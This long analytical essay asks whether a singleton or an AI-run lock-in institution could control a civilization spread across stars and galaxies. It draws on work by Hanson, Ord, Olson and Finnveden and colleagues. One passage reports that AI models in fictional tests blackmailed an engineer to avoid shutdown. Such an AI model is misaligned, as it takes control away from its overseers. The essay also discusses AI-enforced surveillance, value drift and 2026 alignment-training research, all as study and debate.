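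Selection also needs many generations. *Space races*, a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, contrasts Hanson's short hops with much longer ones. Colonists who crossed the Milky Way in hops of 10 light-years would pass through 10,000 generations, but only ten in hops of 10,000 light-years. Selection would then have few generations to build on any difference in speed between colonists. Hanson rules out long hops by assuming that seeds fail more often the farther they fly, but nobody can check that assumption yet.

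### Could anything stop the race?

In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Guive Assadi calls an outcome like Hanson's an "evolutionary future", in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. Assadi gives the example of farming, which spread without anyone deciding that humanity should adopt it. Early farmers were hungrier and sicker than hunter-gatherers, but their land fed more people, so they tended to win when the two groups fought over territory.

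In Assadi's account, three things could prevent such a future:

1. A world government could ban practices that give an advantage but that nobody wants.
2. Separate powers could agree among themselves to avoid those practices and enforce the agreement.
3. Defence could be so much easier than attack that each power could ignore its competitors.

If an evolutionary future is certain without any of the three, its probability is at least the chance that all three fail:

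P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no agreement, given no world government) × P(no strong defence, given neither).

Someone who put these chances at 60, 70 and 50 per cent would have to accept a probability of at least 21 per cent, provided that humanity survived and kept control of its AI. Assadi concludes that only a very confident person could dismiss the possibility. But someone who gave each safeguard an 80 per cent chance, even after the others had failed, would get a minimum of only 0.8 per cent. The probability could be higher than the minimum, because a safeguard may exist without anyone using it well.

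Distance weakens the first two safeguards. A government on Earth can't enforce a ban around other stars without loyal local agents. Agreements between equals need monitoring. The fishers of Alanya in Turkey, one of Assadi's examples, prevent overfishing without an outside authority by assigning each boat a numbered spot and moving every boat to the next spot each day. They can see at once if somebody cheats. Colonies around neighbouring stars would learn of cheating years later, when the cheater's seeds were already on their way.

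Defence could work better. Before ocean-going ships, some remote islanders could keep hunting and gathering because farmers couldn't reach them, and Hanson assumes that even a moderately developed oasis could repel invaders with few resources. Strong defence would let a settled colony live as it liked, but it wouldn't help anyone claim an empty star first. Competition could therefore continue at the frontier after it had stopped among the settled colonies behind it.

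Colonists with other goals might also compete hard while the race lasted, then live by their own values once they were safe. Assadi mentions this possibility but doubts that people would give up so much for benefits so far in the future. This strategy would also require each generation to pass the original values on to the next while living as if it didn't hold them.

### Unity before settlement

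If nobody can unite colonies once they have scattered, a world authority may have to exist before the first ships leave. Hanson describes a "crucial era" that begins when competitive interstellar settlement becomes possible. While the economy near Earth is still growing or innovating quickly, a later, better-equipped expedition could overrun colonists who broke the rules. Later expeditions lose this advantage once growth slows. Under the 1998 model, colonists who want their descendants to win the race should wait until growth at home begins to slow. The most competitive colonists would therefore leave just as the authority was losing its power to punish them.

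After that, catching the colonists would take enormous resources. In a March 1998 mailing-list post, Hanson wrote that the resources needed grow roughly exponentially with the colonists' lead. The colonists already travel at the fastest speed at which a family of colonies can replace its losses, so faster pursuers would shrink in number with every hop. If half the pursuers were lost on each hop, a twenty-hop chase would have to start with about a million ships for one to arrive.

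Safety is another argument for unity. *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* (JordanStone, 2025) lists disasters that might destroy a whole galactic civilization, including self-copying killer machines and vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in the state of empty space that would spread at nearly the speed of light. A single colony could start such a disaster. If there were 100,000 independent colonies and each had a one in a million chance per century of starting one, the chance of at least one within a thousand years would be about 63 per cent. JordanStone concludes that a very strong system of government must exist before the first interstellar mission, and would rather avoid such missions until then.

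Wright and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion about safety. They expect a civilization to become almost impossible to destroy once it is so large that its technology and culture change faster than messages can cross it. By the time killer machines reached the far side of the galaxy, the colonies there would have had many thousands of years to improve their defences. Whether that would be enough depends on what physics allows. There is no known defence against vacuum decay, but nobody knows whether anyone could trigger it.

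One commenter on the LessWrong version of the post expects superintelligent AI to arrive before interstellar travel and to govern the colonies from the start. JordanStone replies that AI might speed up technology enough for a mission to launch before anyone builds a superintelligence. JordanStone concedes that a superintelligence could probably overtake the early ships, but says their passengers might refuse to be governed by it.

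The main objection to uniting before settling other stars is that the authority might never let anyone leave. To stop unauthorized departures, it would have to control every group on Earth able to launch a starship, which would already make it something like a world government. It would also have a motive to keep the ban, because the descendants of free colonists might return, strange and powerful, to contest control of Earth. *Our Likely Future Filter*, a post on Hanson's blog, names a stable, restrictive world government as the biggest obstacle to settling the stars. Once technology stopped improving, such a government would only need to keep its existing powers, without having to be flexible or inventive.

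Freedom and growth on Earth could suffer too. Assadi quotes the economist Bryan Caplan's warning that a global totalitarian state could stagnate without falling behind anyone, and that stagnation might make it more stable, since its rulers could avoid all change more easily than only the changes that threaten them. *Beware Competent World Govt*, also from Hanson's blog, adds that better methods of governing wouldn't necessarily help. A competent world government with the right long-term goals might take humanity to the stars, but one that aimed to preserve itself and please its residents might suppress every rival while its population lived comfortably and gradually died out.

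In *Brightening the Skies*, Crawford accepts that settling space could lead to tyranny or to war between planets, but argues that federal government could reduce both risks. He suggests starting with a stronger United Nations or a World Space Agency. Federalism suits Mars, which is close enough for the members to deliberate together and punish each other. Between stars, a federation would face the same enforcement problem as any other central government.

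A ban on leaving would also have to last as long as Earth can support advanced life, which is perhaps another half a billion years. One commenter on *Our Likely Future Filter* doubts that any government could survive that long. If it fell, someone could leave. Supporters of unity might accept this, since they want to delay departures until good institutions exist rather than ban them permanently. But those institutions would have to keep working after the ships had left. The same post calls it "crazy hard" to allow expeditions but constrain them so heavily and permanently that they can never challenge Earth or develop freely. A world authority could inspect every ship before launch, but once the colonists were light-years away, it would have to rely on whatever it had put on board.

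## A civilization spreading across many galaxies

A government that could wait 200,000 years could get an answer from anywhere in the Milky Way. But the accelerating expansion of space would leave some colonies in more distant galaxies unable ever to send a message home. Better engineering wouldn't change that, so this is the strongest form of the physical objection to a singleton.

The gaps between galaxies are typically about ten times as wide as the galaxies themselves, according to *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026), so signals also take much longer to travel between even neighbouring galaxies than to cross a single one.

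### Why some messages never arrive

Cosmologists usually describe positions in an expanding universe by comoving distance, which leaves out the expansion. Two galaxies that are a billion light-years apart today will still have a comoving distance of a billion light-years when the actual distance between them has doubled. Similarly, stretching a map printed on rubber moves the towns apart, but they stay the same number of grid squares from each other.

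Light always covers one actual light-year per year. Once space has doubled in size, that is only half a comoving light-year, and after another doubling it is a quarter. In the standard model of cosmology, a constant "dark energy" in empty space drives the expansion, and space will eventually double in size about every 12 billion years. Light will therefore cover half as much comoving distance in each such period as in the one before. Like the series 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, these distances never add up to more than a fixed total. If a(t) is the size of space at time t compared with today, the total for light that leaves now is

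R_max = ∫ c/a(t) dt, from today to the infinite future, ≈ 16.6 billion light-years.

This distance is the causal horizon. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calls everything inside it the affectable universe. He puts its radius at 16.5 billion light-years and estimates that it contains about 20 billion galaxies. Ord explains that a signal can sometimes reach a galaxy that is receding from us faster than light, because the expansion also carries the signal away from us once it has crossed some of the space in between. The limit is therefore farther than 14.4 billion light-years, where galaxies start to recede faster than light and where many people mistakenly place it.

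The affectable universe loses about three galaxies a year. *Life Versus Dark Energy* (2018) predicts that any civilization that wants as much energy as possible will rush outwards to secure stars before they pass out of reach. Ord sees little need to hurry, because a delay of a million years would lose only about 0.02 per cent of the galaxies, and a delay of a billion years about 20 per cent. A world authority could take its time building sound institutions before it sent out the first ships, provided that nobody else left first.

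### Olson's distance budget

Olson treats the 16.6 billion light-years as a limit on the total for all stages of a mission. Each stage uses up the comoving distance that light could have covered in the time that stage takes. A ship that travels a distance R at a fraction v of the speed of light uses up R/v, and each one-way message between the new colony and home uses up R.

Suppose the colony signals home, home replies, the colony answers the reply, and so on until they have exchanged n messages. The greatest distance at which this is possible, R_n, uses up the whole budget:

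R_n/v + nR_n = R_max, so R_n = vR_max/(1 + vn).

R_0 is therefore the farthest ships can ever get. R_1 is the farthest a new colony can be and still tell home that it exists, and R_2 is the farthest it can be and still receive an answer. Volume grows with the cube of distance, so the share of the civilization's final volume within R_n is 1/(1 + vn)³.

At half the speed of light, ships can eventually get 8.3 billion light-years from home, but a colony can send a signal back only from within R_1, which is 5.5 billion light-years. While a ship travels to R_1, light could cover 11.1 billion of the 16.6 billion light-years it can ever cover, which leaves the 5.5 billion that the colony's first signal needs to get home. About 30 per cent of the reachable volume (1/1.5³) is inside R_1, and colonies in the other 70 per cent can never send a signal home.

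| Speed of expansion | Farthest the ships ever get | Share of the volume that can signal home | Share that can also get a reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of light speed | 1.7 billion light-years | 75% | 58% |
| 26% | 4.3 billion light-years | 50% | 28% |
| 50% | 8.3 billion light-years | 30% | 12.5% |
| Close to 100% | 16.6 billion light-years | 12.5% | 4% |

With slower ships, a larger share of the civilization stays in contact, but only because it settles much less space. The region inside R_1 is more than 160 times larger for ships close to the speed of light than for ships at a tenth of that speed, so a central power couldn't enlarge its territory by using slower ships. Relay stations wouldn't help either, because a relayed message can't arrive sooner than light sent directly from the source.

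Olson assumes that the frontier advances at a steady average speed and that no other civilization gets in the way. The expansion of space gradually slows anything that coasts through it, so ships would have to accelerate again at each stop or keep their engines running to maintain that average.

Orders from home can travel beyond R_1, the limit for reports from the colonies. Colonists who travel at half the speed of light to a galaxy 7 billion light-years away use 14 billion light-years of the budget on the journey, which leaves too little for a signal home. But signals that left home during their journey will keep reaching them for as long as the colony lasts. A central power could broadcast laws to its entire civilization this way, but beyond R_1 it could never find out whether anyone obeyed them, or correct a law that turned out badly.

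### A limited number of replies

Even colonies well inside R_1 can exchange only a limited number of messages with home. Rearranging Olson's equation gives this number as n = R_max/R − 1/v, where R is the distance to the colony and v is the speed of the ships that settled it. For nearby galaxies, the speed of the ships makes almost no difference to n.

| Destination | Distance | Messages before contact ends | Shortest wait for an answer |
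|---|---|---|---|
| NGC 300, the nearest large galaxy outside our own group | 6 million light-years | about 2,770 | 12 million years |
| IC 342 group, the nearest separate group | 11 million light-years | about 1,510 | 22 million years |
| Perseus–Pisces supercluster | 230 million light-years | about 70 | 460 million years |

Two distant parts of a civilization can send each other messages of any length, but they can respond to each other only a limited number of times. Home and Perseus–Pisces could complete about 35 exchanges in the rest of time. The first would take about as long as plants have lived on land, and later ones would take longer because the distance between them would have grown.

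With NGC 300, almost 1,400 exchanges would be possible, enough to revise a constitution many times. But the wait for the first answer would be about forty times as long as our species has existed, so the home civilization could not count on its reply reaching the same kind of beings or the same kind of government.

Olson's limit doesn't apply where gravity is strong enough to hold galaxies together against cosmic expansion. The Milky Way is in one such group, the Local Group, which has about 55 galaxies by Ord's count. Its inhabitants could stay in contact indefinitely, with delays of up to millions of years at first. The delays would shrink as the galaxies merged, and Ord expects the mergers to finish in about 450 billion years.

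### The era of isolation

In about 150 billion years, the Local Group will be unable to affect any galaxy outside it. Other groups and clusters will become isolated at around the same time. Ord calls the time before this the era of connection and the time after it the era of isolation.

During the era of connection, a civilization could still try to keep its outposts' goals in harmony. But contact could also let a war or a harmful ideology spread from one outpost to the rest. Ord thinks an important task in this era would be to set each outpost on a good course before it was cut off, since nobody could correct it afterwards.

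The era of isolation would last far longer. The smallest stars will burn for trillions of years, and a civilization could draw on other sources of energy after that. Ord expects most lives to be lived in this era. He thinks isolation would make civilization as a whole much safer, since a disaster in one group couldn't reach another, and that it might allow each outpost more liberty.

The outpost as a whole would have that liberty, but the people in it might not. A tyranny that controlled an entire group of galaxies would have no neighbours to check it. The expansion of the universe, which breaks up an intergalactic power, would protect a singleton confined to one group from outsiders for almost all of the future.

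Such a singleton might also be much larger than the Local Group. Ord points out that a civilization could move to a bigger cluster while it was still reachable, such as the Virgo cluster, which is about 50 million light-years away and has around 1,000 galaxies. A civilization might even gather matter from elsewhere. Ord's "generous upper bound" on how much it could collect is about 2 billion galaxies' worth, because nothing could bring matter back from more than half the radius of the affectable universe.

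### If dark energy fades

All these limits assume that the expansion will keep accelerating forever, and recent observations have made that less certain. The Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), a survey that maps tens of millions of galaxies, has found signs that dark energy is getting weaker. *Does DESI point towards transient cosmic acceleration?* (Ahmad, Hussain and colleagues, 2026) reports that DESI's data, combined with other measurements, give evidence against constant dark energy of 2.6 to 3.9 standard deviations, depending on which collection of supernovae is included. Physicists usually require five standard deviations before they claim a discovery.

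Tucker (2026), in *Supernovae Unite*, describes merging two of the main supernova collections into one consistent set of 2,884 exploding stars. The merged set favors changing dark energy by 2.5 or 3.1 standard deviations, depending on the method, but a Bayesian comparison of the two models shows only a weak preference for it. Schilling (2026), in *Dark energy could be fading*, quotes Catherine Heymans, who is "very convinced" by the DESI result, and George Efstathiou, who is confident that the DESI team has misinterpreted its data. The first dark energy results from the full five-year survey are expected in 2027, according to UKRI's *DESI completes 3D map of the Universe and continues exploring*.

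Dark energy could weaken somewhat without removing the horizon. Ord explains that the number of reachable galaxies stays finite as long as the expansion keeps accelerating. The horizon disappears if the acceleration ends and the expansion slows without reversing. *Thawing quintessence and transient cosmic acceleration in light of DESI* (de Souza, Rodrigues and Alcaniz, 2025) presents a model in which this happens, with the acceleration ending in about 3 billion years. The model does about as well as constant dark energy in the paper's statistical comparison.

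A third possibility is that the universe stops expanding and collapses. *Evolving dark energy after DESI* (Gialamas 2026) fits a model to the data and finds a 93.8 per cent probability of collapse. That figure depends heavily on the model and its starting assumptions, and the best-fitting version is one of the few without a collapse. A collapse would also limit communication, because signals could travel only until it was complete.

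If the horizon did disappear, every colony could eventually report home and receive a reply, though many would wait billions of years for it. But Ord notes that a civilization with no limit on its travel would sooner or later meet others that had arisen independently, provided the universe is large enough. A central power would then have to share its surroundings with powers it had never controlled.

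### Why settle places that can never report back?

Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* that even an AI that cared only about its home planet would have reasons to gather resources from the rest of the cosmos. It could use them to build computers that worked out how to run the planet better, or to add ever stronger defences. Olson replies that these benefits fall to exactly zero beyond R_1, because by the time colonists arrive there, nothing that sets out from there can reach home, whether a useful discovery or an invading fleet. With ships travelling close to the speed of light, such an AI would have no use for seven eighths of the volume it could settle.

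Raw materials have an even shorter range than messages because they must come back at the speed of a ship. If the return journey is as slow as the outward one, they can come from at most half of R_0. A sphere of that radius has one eighth of the volume of a sphere of radius R_0, whatever the ship's speed.

An AI that mainly wanted computing power might not need distant galaxies. Erasing a bit of information takes less energy at lower temperatures, and the universe is cooling. Distant galaxies would have to do their computing while space was still relatively warm, in order to send the results home before the era of isolation. Ord estimates that a billion of them might add only about as much computation as one galaxy could do if it waited until the universe was 500 billion years old. He cautions that hardware may never work at such low temperatures.

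An agent that values distant settlements for their own sake has a reason to go farther. Olson compares this to caring about one's remote descendants, who can never help or even meet their ancestors. Expansion could also continue without anyone planning it, if each colony found its own reasons to settle the next galaxy. It would then continue however much the colonists' values changed.

A singleton that wanted to stop expanding at R_1 would have trouble enforcing that limit. Every colony is at the centre of its own horizon, so a colony at R_1 could settle galaxies farther out and still hear from them. It would have the same selfish reasons to expand that home once had. Home could forbid this in advance, but the colony would stop only if it still wanted what home wanted. Home couldn't enforce the ban, because the colony's first report would arrive too late for home to send back an order that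 could reach the colony.

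## An institution run by identical copies

The main reply to the physical objection is that a colony with exactly the same goals as home doesn't need orders from home. Light delay prevents a centre from commanding distant parts in time, but the centre needs to command only the parts that would otherwise act differently. The owner of an AI can run identical copies of it everywhere, which no emperor could do with a loyal governor.

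The fullest case for the reply is *AGI and Lock-In* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022), which Forethought published on its own site in 2023. It partly grew out of earlier work by Riedel, a physicist who had reviewed the arguments in *Value lock-in notes* (2021). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. According to the paper, AGI would make three things possible:

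1. An institution could preserve detailed values far into the future without losing any information.
2. With enough investment, people could build an institution out of AI systems that pursued those values competently and faithfully, until something outside stopped it or the values themselves required it to stop.
3. If a large majority of the world's economic and military powers set up such an institution and gave it the means to defend itself, it could last for at least millions of years and perhaps trillions.

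The last claim assumes that most of the world's power already backs the institution. The paper says little about how that would happen, though it suggests that rival governments could jointly design AI systems that embody a compromise between them, then give those systems enough military power to enforce it. The institution also wouldn't have to be perfectly stable at first. Its founders could aim for a few decades of stability, use that time to learn how to build more reliable AI, and then extend the period to centuries.

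All three claims are about what is feasible, not what will happen. Finnveden and colleagues consider the arguments about storage and defence solid, but they are less sure that AI systems would keep their goals. They are most confident about stability for millions of years on Earth, because a civilization willing to give up growth and new technology could stagnate. To last a trillion years, it would also have to travel to other stars and survive any threats from undiscovered physics. Leaving aliens aside, they think it more likely than not that some society could manage this.

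### Five copies and a majority vote

Digital error correction means storing information redundantly, so that a computer can find and repair damaged copies. Suppose five computers each hold the institution's values. Once a day they compare their copies, and any computer that disagrees with the majority replaces its version with the majority's. Each copy has a probability p = 0.001 of becoming corrupted between one comparison and the next, and the failures are independent of each other. The institution loses its values only if at least three copies fail on the same day and happen to agree on the same wrong version. There are ten ways to pick three copies out of five, so even if corrupted copies always agreed with each other, the probability would be about

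10 × p³ = 10 × 0.001³ = 10⁻⁸, or 1 in 100 million.

A day is short compared with a billion years, so even this small risk adds up. Extra copies reduce it very quickly.

| Number of copies | Chance of losing the majority on a given day | Average time until it happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 2.7 years |
| 3 | 1 in 330,000 | 900 years |
| 5 | 1 in 100 million | 270,000 years |
| 7 | 1 in 29 billion | 78 million years |
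| 9 | 1 in 8 trillion | 22 billion years |
| 11 | 1 in 2,200 trillion | 6 trillion years |

In a comment on the paper, Trammell asked how much extra storage it would take to keep a petabyte (a million gigabytes) for a billion years with less than a 1 per cent chance of any error. Finnveden answered using a quoted error rate for ordinary computer memory, about a 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ chance per day that a given bit flips. At that rate, a single unprotected bit would have a 0.4 per cent chance of staying unchanged for a billion years. With three copies of every bit and daily repairs, the petabyte would still pick up a million or more errors. With five copies, it would have a 99.99 per cent chance of having no errors.

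Finnveden then added backups in five places, in case an earthquake or a careless user destroyed one. A destroyed copy is less dangerous than a corrupted one because it is obvious which copy is missing, so the institution can rebuild the rest from a single surviving copy. Keeping five copies of every bit in each of five places takes 25 times the original storage. The scheme also needs a working civilization to supply electricity and replace old hardware.

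Trammell wondered whether a civilization that spent 96 per cent of its storage on redundancy would lose out to less careful rivals. Finnveden replied that only a few crucial files would need this much protection, such as the minds of a few decision-makers. Careless rivals might not gain much anyway, because random errors could divide them into quarrelling factions and leave them easy to conquer.

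### When all the copies fail together

This calculation multiplies probabilities, which is correct only if the failures are independent. Suppose that each day there is also a one in a million chance that a faulty software update corrupts every copy at once. This would happen about every 2,700 years on average, whether the institution had five copies or five thousand. Distance gives some protection against shared failures. A single asteroid can't hit two planets, and a colony light-years away could wait to hear how an update had worked elsewhere before installing it.

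An attacker is more dangerous than an accident because the attacker can choose to corrupt three copies on the same day. Identical copies also have identical weaknesses, so a method that works against one probably works against all of them. Finnveden and colleagues name cybersecurity as their main uncertainty about how much control the institution would need, since a single hack might do worldwide damage in a highly centralized world. The institution could run different software at each site, but the copies would then no longer be identical and might start to disagree about hard questions.

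Error correction also cannot fix a flaw in the original. If the founders made a mistake, five perfect copies will all vote for it for as long as they last. In an interview with Robert Wiblin recorded in February 2026, the philosopher William MacAskill gave this as a reason not to lock in today's best guesses about a good future, which may contain errors that nobody can see yet.

### Storing values and applying them

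Even a perfect record of someone's values may not settle how those values apply to a situation the person never imagined. People have preserved the Bible for centuries, but nobody can ask its writers about a new technology. Finnveden and colleagues suggest storing whole minds instead of texts. These could be emulations of the founders' brains, or AI systems that had spent a long time discussing difficult cases with the founders. When a hard question came up, the institution could start a fresh copy of one of these minds, explain the facts and follow its ruling.

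But learning the facts might change the judge's goals. Even if error correction ensures that a computer carries out each step correctly, a mind can still change its goals because of something it learns. The problem would mostly disappear if an AI kept its goals in a separate file that learning couldn't change. Jim Buhler, another commenter, pointed out that lock-in would then be the default, and Finnveden agreed that storing the file redundantly would be enough to preserve that AI's goals. Human values, though, seem to be spread across many habits, intuitions and ways of thinking, and an AI's values may be too.

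It can also be hard to tell value drift from good judgement. Suppose the founders ordered the institution to preserve democracy, and people later learned to copy themselves. If a judge rules that a person's million copies must share one vote, it may be applying the founders' values or replacing them. Finnveden and colleagues propose three warning signs:

- The ruling plainly contradicts the founders' instructions.
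- A copy of the judge that knows less, after hearing an honest summary of the ruling, is sure that it breaks a rule.
- Several copies reach different rulings because they heard the arguments in different orders.

Such signs would flag many kinds of drift, but also some kinds of moral progress. Many eighteenth-century legislators, given an honest summary of the case for votes for women, would have been sure that it broke their rules.

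### The price of staying the same

Finnveden and colleagues describe several safeguards an institution could use against drift, and nearly all of them reduce its ability to learn. The simplest is to reset its AI systems often. An AI that inspects cargo could return to a well-tested state every night, which would stop changes in its goals from building up but would also erase whatever it had learned that day.

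An engineer who spends ten years designing a reactor can't start again every morning. Copies that knew less about the project could supervise the engineer instead, approving each new design and repeatedly testing the engineer's loyalty. They might also have tools for reading the engineer's thoughts. But the project can move only as fast as its supervisors can check the work, and they may have to reject good ideas they don't understand.

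For the most important decisions, the institution could start many fresh copies of a judge, give each a different summary of the evidence, let them argue, and take a majority vote. This would remove random drift, such as a judge being swayed by whichever argument came last. It wouldn't help against an argument that misled every copy in the same way.

The only safeguard against such arguments is to avoid them. The institution could refuse to study dangerous questions, settle for safe choices that weren't the best, and use weak AI systems to recognize troublesome arguments and keep them away from stronger systems. It could even stop all work in philosophy. If that didn't seem safe enough, it could stop all technological and social change. But if it did so too early, it might never be able to leave the Earth before the Sun made it uninhabitable.

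Wei Dai, in a comment on *AGI and Lock-In*, doubted that avoidance would work. For example, a civilization might lock in the goal of producing as much pleasure as possible, and one of its AIs might then find an argument that a new kind of pleasure-producing matter would be twice as efficient. If the argument were wrong, but all the AIs shared the flaw in reasoning that made it convincing, every copy would accept it. The civilization would then begin to fill its territory with something its founders never wanted. Wei Dai didn't see how anyone could build a filter that reliably caught such arguments. New technologies also raise philosophical questions about how to use them safely, so it may be impossible to stop doing philosophy while continuing to do engineering.

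Finnveden answered that an institution could succeed by being "unreasonably conservative". Most of its AIs would do narrow jobs, a few would work on engineering, and none would do anything that looked like ethics. This seemed a bad idea to Finnveden, who was more hopeful about civilizations that kept thinking about their values with plenty of time and an open mind.

Wei Dai also thought that the losses lock-in would cause mattered more than whether it was feasible. If the only way to achieve it wasted 99 per cent of what the universe could offer, few people with ambitious ideals would choose it. This is a strong objection to lock-in as a plan for a good future, but it is less likely to deter a tyrant. A ruler who mainly wants to stay in power on one planet may not mind giving up philosophy, progress and expansion into space.

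### Surveillance and the ban on leaving

An institution whose AIs stayed loyal would still have to deal with everyone else. Finnveden and colleagues discuss a "dominant institution", which has uncontested military and economic power, can produce any number of stably loyal AI agents, and tries to keep its power for as long as possible. Strikes and mutinies couldn't hurt it because its agents could do every necessary job, from growing food to commanding the army. Opponents would have to actively harm it, and it could watch for that.

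In the extreme case, the institution could assign one human-level AI to watch each person all the time. Finnveden and colleagues start from a 2022 price of about $10 an hour for a set of chips with roughly the computing power of a human brain. At that price, watching 8 billion people would cost about $700 trillion a year, several times the output of the world economy. But the price of computing has historically fallen by a factor of 6 to 300 per decade. If that continued, the annual cost would fall to $7 trillion within about 8 to 26 years, and an economy run by AI might be far larger by then.

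The institution probably wouldn't need such complete surveillance, because it would mainly have to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction or a rival power of similar strength. If its agents were reliably loyal, it could let everyone else say and believe what they liked. It could even let them change its policies by voting, if its founders had included this in its goals.

However, the institution would have to prevent unauthorized departures into space. Even with perfect surveillance at home, a single ship that got away could found a free colony that might one day become strong enough to threaten the institution. Finnveden and colleagues think this danger would probably end once the institution's own colonists controlled all the resources within reach.

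Natural disasters are a smaller threat. Finnveden and colleagues cite an estimate that such disasters have about a 1 in 10,000 chance per century of permanently destroying human civilization, which would give it a million years on average. An AI civilization should last longer. The worst asteroid impacts and volcanic eruptions kill mainly by filling the air with dust that blocks the sunlight crops need, but computers could run on nuclear power until the dust settled.

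### Colonies that can't consult each other

On one planet, every agent could refer hard questions to the same central judges. Finnveden and colleagues expect an institution with complex goals to prefer this wherever communication allows. It could put much effort into getting each ruling right, and all its agents would follow the same one. Supervisors would only have to check that an agent understood the rulings and meant to obey them, which is easier than checking that it shared a whole system of values. If each part of the institution interpreted the values for itself, the parts' goals might gradually diverge and bring them into conflict.

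Light delay makes the central judges less useful as the institution spreads. A colony at Proxima Centauri would wait eight and a half years for a ruling, and colonies in the most distant galaxies would never get one. Those distant colonies would have to bring their own judges, an arrangement that Finnveden and colleagues consider more likely to cause drift. Distance therefore makes the institution less reliable but not impossible. An institution that only needed to outlive the Sun could avoid most of the problem by settling only a few neighbouring stars.

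Storing the values would still be easy over any distance. Each colony would need its own set of copies because it couldn't count on repairs from outside, but the number of copies it needs grows slowly with the number of colonies. With the same daily failure rate as before, nineteen copies in each of ten billion colonies would give about a 1 in 3,000 chance that even one colony lost its original values within a billion years. If colonies copied their values this exactly, there would be no differences in values for Hanson's race to the frontier to select.

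Colonies with identical values could still develop different habits and methods. According to Finnveden and colleagues, colonies that met could settle such differences by following a procedure they had all stored before separating. For example, two colonies might start a fresh copy of the same original judge, tell it both their histories and accept its decision.

This procedure should work for disagreements about methods, since both sides would want it to succeed. It is much less reliable if one colony's goals have drifted, because that colony may no longer care about the procedure. It could also show visitors a perfect copy of the original judge while pursuing other goals. The loyal colony would then have to use force, and the result would depend on whether one colony can successfully invade another.

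### Hanson's and Karnofsky's doubts

Hanson's *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022) reviews *What We Owe the Future*, in which MacAskill argues that AI could let one group impose its values on the world forever. Hanson replies that living forever is not enough to keep values stable. Firms, clubs, cities and nations can outlive all their members, yet their values often change a great deal. Software doesn't die either, but its values also change, and it "consistently rots". Hanson also doubts that AI systems will keep their values in a separate part that learning doesn't change.

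According to Finnveden and colleagues, past governments changed because foreigners invaded or influenced them, leaders died, new technology favoured new values, and soldiers or officials joined rebellions. A world institution run by loyal AI would have no foreign rivals, mortal leaders or disloyal soldiers. The death of leaders may matter less than people assume. An analysis by Anders Sandberg suggests that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer without ageing, although the economist Bryan Caplan considers succession by far the biggest cause of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. Sandberg's analysis supports Hanson's view that immortality alone would achieve little, but we can't infer from it how long a regime would last if all the causes disappeared together, because that has never happened.

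His point about software is harder to answer. An old program can stop working even if nobody has altered it, because the machines and other programs around it have changed. Error correction wouldn't help, because it would only keep the program as it was. An institution that controlled its surroundings could slow this decay by preventing change, but it would stagnate.

Hanson adds that any power from Earth would meet competing aliens in roughly a billion years, so it would not go unchallenged forever. Finnveden and colleagues also treat aliens as the main exception to their argument, and cite models in which first contact is probably billions of years away. The two sides largely agree on this, and even a billion years of tyranny would be a catastrophe.

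Holden Karnofsky has argued that this may be the most important century in history, but he counts lock-in among the weakest parts of that argument. In *Weak point in "most important century"* (2021), he accepts that technology could remove many causes of change, including ageing, the replacement of one generation by the next, and rulers' limited knowledge of what their subjects are doing. He thinks competition between societies is the cause technology is least likely to remove, because a government with complete control at home can still be attacked from outside.

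Karnofsky thinks competition could end in three ways, much the same as those Assadi lists: one dominant power, an agreement among the major powers, or defence that is much easier than attack. If none of these happened, competition might keep reshaping societies indefinitely, perhaps in a predictable direction, as in Hanson's race to the frontier. Finnveden and colleagues avoid this objection by assuming that most of the world's power supports the institution from the start. Their argument shows how a winner could keep its power, but gives little reason to expect that anyone will win.

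### What AI training showed in 2026

The argument also assumes that people can build AI systems with the goals they intend. Michael Plant, commenting on *AGI and Lock-In*, noticed a tension between this assumption and the common warning that nobody will be able to align AI. Finnveden replied that many people who give this warning think alignment is possible in principle but don't expect anyone to solve it in time. A dominant institution would face an easier problem than today's companies do. It would need only human-level AI, and it could use slow and expensive methods because it could ban any competitor that used faster ones.

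Research in 2026 gives mixed evidence on how well training can instil goals. In earlier experiments, AI models from several companies sometimes misbehaved in fictional dilemmas, for instance by blackmailing an engineer who was about to shut them down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried different ways of training older Claude models to behave better. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas reduced its own misbehaviour on one test of this kind to about zero, although giving advice is very different from facing the dilemma. Training on cases that closely resembled the test improved the model's score on that test but not its results in separate audits.

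A model's earlier training also matters. Before the usual alignment training, Li, Wichers and colleagues gave models documents that discussed how they were supposed to behave (*Model Spec Midtraining*, 2026). Two models that read different documents could end up with different values even after identical alignment training. An institution that retrained its agents separately in each colony might therefore get different results from the same lessons, a problem it would avoid by copying finished agents exactly.

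But exact copies also share whatever their training got wrong. If a system behaves well on Earth and badly in some situation that its trainers never tested, every copy that meets that situation may behave badly in the same way. Poor generalization is therefore a correlated error, which a majority vote can't correct. The 2026 findings concern current methods and are weak evidence about what a rich institution might achieve after centuries of work. But they suggest that an institution founded with today's methods could end up preserving goals that its founders never chose.

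### Do the copies form one singleton?

Under Bostrom's definition, a singleton can have shared values instead of a ruler, as long as those values produce coordinated action and the singleton can put down threats to its supremacy. Identical copies can coordinate without messages on anything they have foreseen, just as two friends who get separated don't need to phone each other if they've already agreed where to meet. The copies could decide in advance which colony will settle which star, which weapons to ban and what to do about a colony that breaks the rules. Without messages, they can't coordinate a response to a surprise that only one of them knows about.

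Colonies that can still reach each other therefore form one singleton, however slow their messages are, if they keep to their common plan and can together contain any colony that abandons it. If they can't contain such a colony, they are a group of similar states, because nothing protects the order they share. Colonies beyond each other's causal horizons can't affect each other, so each isolated region would be a separate singleton with the same goals. This difference might not matter to the inhabitants, since a copy of a tyrant would be just as hard to live under after losing contact with the original.

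Lock-in might not require a singleton. In a reply to another commenter, Finnveden agreed that competition between several powers could prevent lock-in, but thought there was a real chance that it wouldn't. The powers might set up a stable compromise institution together. Each might also make itself stable separately, with no power above them, if defence was so much easier than attack that their future dealings became predictable. The paper suggests that this could happen with little deliberate effort once technology had stopped improving, people had stopped dying of old age, anyone could cheaply align AI with any goal, and AI systems with different goals competed equally well.

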